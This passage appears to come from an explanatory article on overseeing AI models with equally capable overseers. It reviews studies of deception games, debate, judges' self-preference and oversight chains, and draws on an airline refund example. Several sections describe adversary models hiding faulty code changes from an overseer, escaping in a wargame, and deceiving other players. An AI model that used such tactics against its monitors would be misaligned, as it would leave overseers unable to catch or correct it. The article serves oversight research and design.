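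The code audit result looks the most worrying. Overseers started ahead, but their rating hardly rose with general ability, while the adversaries' rating rose steeply. To win, an adversary had to change a program so that it failed on one chosen input, still passed its ordinary tests and didn't look suspicious to the overseer. Stronger adversaries won more often mainly because more of their changes worked. Their working changes were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker adversaries.

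The steep line therefore reflects programming skill more than deception. It should level off once nearly every change works. That may already have happened, since the models date from early 2025 and newer ones are much better programmers. But the altered programs were short, and the tampering was often obvious to people. A model that hides a change across many files might benefit from extra ability in ways this game couldn't measure.

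In the wargame and the debates, the adversary's rating barely rose. In debate, this follows almost directly from the rules, because improving both debaters strengthens the case for the right answer as well as the wrong one. The wargame result is harder to interpret because a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided whether the AI had escaped. It put the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, into 12% of the transcripts, so its storytelling patterns may partly explain the flat rating. Escaping in a story is also very different from actually escaping.

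The best-known figures from this work concern unequal models. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the wargame, 10.0% in the code audit, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate when the overseen model is 400 general Elo points stronger than the first trusted overseer. These estimates are extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

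### Deception and detection with one model in every seat

In the party game Mafia, a few players have secret roles and the others try to identify them. If one model plays every role, the game is a test of deception against detection at equal capability. The result still depends partly on the rules, which may favour one side regardless of how well it plays.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) ran games with three traitors and seven loyal players. Each night, the traitors privately eliminated one player, and then everyone discussed and voted on whom to expel.

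| Model in every seat | Traitors who survived | Loyal players' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

A random vote on the first day would name a traitor about 38% of the time, so GPT-4o's loyal players did much worse than guessing. Curvo suggests that deception may improve faster than detection as models get stronger. Three models with ten games each are weak evidence for that, and other games have given different results.

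*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play five such games against copies of themselves, with 30 or 60 games per model. The table shows the share of games the deceiving side won for five of the models, ordered from the highest overall rating on the left to the lowest on the right.

| Game | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 37% | 40% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
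| Spyfall | 33% | 23% | 23% | 32% | 30% |
| Chameleon | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Undercover | 7% | 0% | 17% | 45% | 57% |
| Resistance | 33% | 67% | 93% | 48% | 15% |

The choice of game affected the results more than the choice of model. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. The player who doesn't know it is the Chameleon, who if caught can still win by guessing the word. The Chameleon won at least 90% of games with each of the ten models. The rules favour the Chameleon even when everyone plays at random, but the models made it easier to win by naming the word while explaining their suspicions. In a separate tournament between different models, a caught Chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games in which someone had named it during the discussion, and in 15% of games in which no one had.

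In Undercover, a minority of players have a slightly different word from everyone else and must work out that they are the odd ones out. The minority won between 45% and 67% of games with the four smallest models, but at most 18% with the other six. Detection evidently improved faster than deception in this game, the opposite of what Curvo suggests.

The results for GPT-4o are especially puzzling. Its traitors almost always survived, but its werewolves lost 60% of their games, even though Werewolves has nearly the same rules as *The Traitors*. One likely reason is that Werewolves includes a Seer, a player on the majority side who can privately learn other players' true roles. The loyal players in *The Traitors* had no such way to learn roles. The games also differed in the number of players and the instructions, among other things.

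He and colleagues tested how much the Seer's information mattered by replaying their tournament games without any discussion. The werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the accuracy of the other villagers' votes fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. Letting each player reason privately instead of talking recovered little of the loss, so the villagers had benefited mostly from what other players told them.

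A model's results against weaker or stronger opponents can be a poor guide to its results against equals. In the game Werewolf, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37% against copies of itself.

The deceiving side may also gain more from practice. After ten games of Werewolves, GPT-5-mini wrote itself a strategy guide. Giving a guide only to the werewolves raised their win rate from 37% to 67%, while giving one only to the villagers raised theirs from 63% to 72%. Guides for two other games made little difference, and later revisions generally helped less than the first versions.

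An older experiment shows that persuasion can override evidence. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, tested four OpenAI models in a murder game where players vote to banish the suspected killer. When the same model played every role, the group banished the killer in 32%, 56%, 43% and 26% of games, from the weakest model to the strongest, with no steady trend. Discussion helped the group overall, but with one of the GPT-3 models, witnesses to the murder named the right killer 82% of the time without discussion and only 70% after hearing the killer's denial.

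### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as an oversight method in which one AI system exposes another's mistakes. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model decides which is right. At the airline, one copy of the refund model might argue that a customer's claim is genuine while another argues that it is false. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge can reach the right answer even if they could not have found it alone.

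Most researchers test debate with judges weaker than the debaters, because debate is meant to help weaker judges. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide a clean comparison in which the judge and debaters are the same model. Engels and colleagues found that stronger judges did better on three of four sets of questions, but those judges may simply have known more of the answers already.

The nearest evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In its version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and argues for it, and a critic running on the same model says whether it agrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone. The paper scores the judge on how well it identifies both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge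 that approved everything would score badly.

| Debating model | Judge | Points gained from adding the critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked itself (without critic, with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1 | 82%, 31% |
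| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0 | 67%, 53% |

In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the bottom two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the critic made no clear difference. The judges in those two pairings also checked less themselves once a critic had given an opinion. Because both problems occurred together, and in only two pairings, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

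The debating model could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so equal skill at checking didn't mean equal capability. Still, the results suggest that debate would add little if all three roles used the same model and had the same information, because the critic would seldom notice a flaw that the judge couldn't have found. Giving the critic an advantage, such as more time or the ability to run the code, could make it useful again.

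A long debate also added little. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full exchange or only the opening statements. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved. That matters when the verdicts are used to train a model, because each wrong approval rewards a bad answer.

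### Judges who start with an opinion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
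| People | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The only AI judges that improved, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were probably also among the closest to Opus 4.5 in capability. A judge may need to be nearly as strong as the debaters to benefit. But only GPT-5.2's gain was large enough to rule out chance with any confidence, and Gemini 3 Flash had little room to improve.

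People started with much lower accuracy, partly because the researchers made sure about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. They improved because they heard both sides, since their accuracy went from 51% to 49% when a single model argued for one answer and they could question it.

Carro and colleagues also tested discussion among equal judges. They instructed three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false belief, then had them read a debate and discuss it. When only one judge started with the right answer, it abandoned that answer 26% of the time, but when only one started with the wrong answer, it corrected itself just 18% of the time. With three judges drawn at random from five models, a lone correct judge was misled 19% of the time and a lone mistaken judge was corrected 26% of the time, so discussion was then more likely to correct a lone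 judge than to mislead one.

Larger panels showed a similar difference. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven, but changed it from 51% to 48% in panels of seven identical judges. Requiring three identical judges to agree on an answer lowered the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%. The starting beliefs were artificial, and judges might give up a real opinion less easily. Even so, the results show that discussion can spread an error to a judge that had avoided it, which adds to the existing problem of correlated errors among checkers.

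### Judges that prefer their own work

An overseer may also show *self-preference*, rating its own output more highly than it deserves. Elasky and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues (2023) listed this bias among the systematic failings of AI judges, along with favouring longer answers and being swayed by the order of the answers. An overseer that is a copy of the refund model is close to marking its own work, and Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour similar models supports this concern.

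Self-preference doesn't always change a result. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes seven debate tournaments, each with the same four debaters but a different judge. When Mistral Large, one of the debaters, was the judge, it awarded itself 209 wins and the runner-up, GPT-4o mini, 176. But every other judge except the weakest ranked the debaters in the same order, so Mistral Large's first place didn't depend on its own judging.

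*SocialGym* offers another check on whether AI judges favour models from their own developer. Qwen3.8-27B scored transcripts of games played by models from several developers. Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 3 4B had almost identical Elo ratings from the games, but the Qwen judge gave Gemma a slightly higher average score. The judge could see who had won, which probably left less room for favouritism.

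Bias should matter most when the decision is close. Suppose self-preference multiplies an overseer's odds of approving a decision by 1.5. If it would otherwise approve a doubtful refund half the time, it would approve it 60% of the time with the bias. If it would otherwise approve an obviously bad refund 5% of the time, the bias would raise that only to about 7%. The debaters in the tournaments differed a lot in ability, so a bias of this size might not have changed their ranking. Work by equally capable models is harder to rank, so a small preference could decide the result.

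### Designing the overseer's job

A developer can choose the oversight task as well as the model. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from general ability than the adversary does. In the airline example, if the overseer judges whether a refund sounds reasonable, a more persuasive refund model can get more refunds approved. If the refund model must instead cite the record of a cancelled flight, and the overseer looks the flight up, being more persuasive helps very little.

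The overseer should get those facts directly. If it reads only the refund model's summary of a conversation, it is much like the loyal players in *The Traitors*, who could judge only by what other players said and how they voted. With access to the booking system, it is more like the Seer. Several overseers working together also need a way to share such facts, since the villagers lost most of their advantage when the Seer couldn't speak.

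Before adding a critic, the airline can test whether it would help. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking that the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. A few hundred old refunds with known outcomes would be enough for a rough test. If a critic running on the same model does no better than the judge, giving the critic access to the booking system or using a different model would help more than adding rounds of argument.

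The evidence favours panels of judges from different developers who vote separately before discussing the case. In these tests, identical judges gained nothing from discussion, and forcing them to agree made their decisions worse. Separate votes also record disagreement, which an airline could use to decide which refunds a person should review.

People can help even if they know less than the models, but their judgements vary in quality. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of people's answers after a debate were correct. When people were at least 85% confident, 75% of their answers were correct, but only about 28% of all answers were that confident. An airline could act on the confident answers and send the rest to someone with more time or expertise, but an error rate of one in four would still be too high for large refunds.

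An overseer that works well today also needs retesting when the airline upgrades both models. In the invented example with slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, the overseer won 67% of contests before the upgrades but lost most of them afterward, and no one could have predicted this from the 67% figure alone. Running the same test on two or three generations of models would give a first estimate of the slopes. The tests should pair each overseer with an adversary from its own generation and count honest mistakes separately from deliberate attempts to deceive.

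Equal-capability tests also matter for overseeing models that are stronger than any trusted overseer. One proposal is a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every check does. Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger in general capability than the first overseer, and each of those points adds one rating point both as an overseer and as an adversary. If overseers lead equally capable adversaries by 400 rating points, checking the final model directly works 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each check works 76% of the time and both work about 58% of the time, so the chain is the better choice.

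If overseers have no advantage over equally capable adversaries, a direct check works 9% of the time. A two-step chain succeeds about 6% of the time, because each step works 24% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that, when both roles improve at this same rate, adding steps never helps an overseer without such an advantage. A developer planning a chain would therefore need to know how its overseers perform against equally capable models before deciding how many steps to add.
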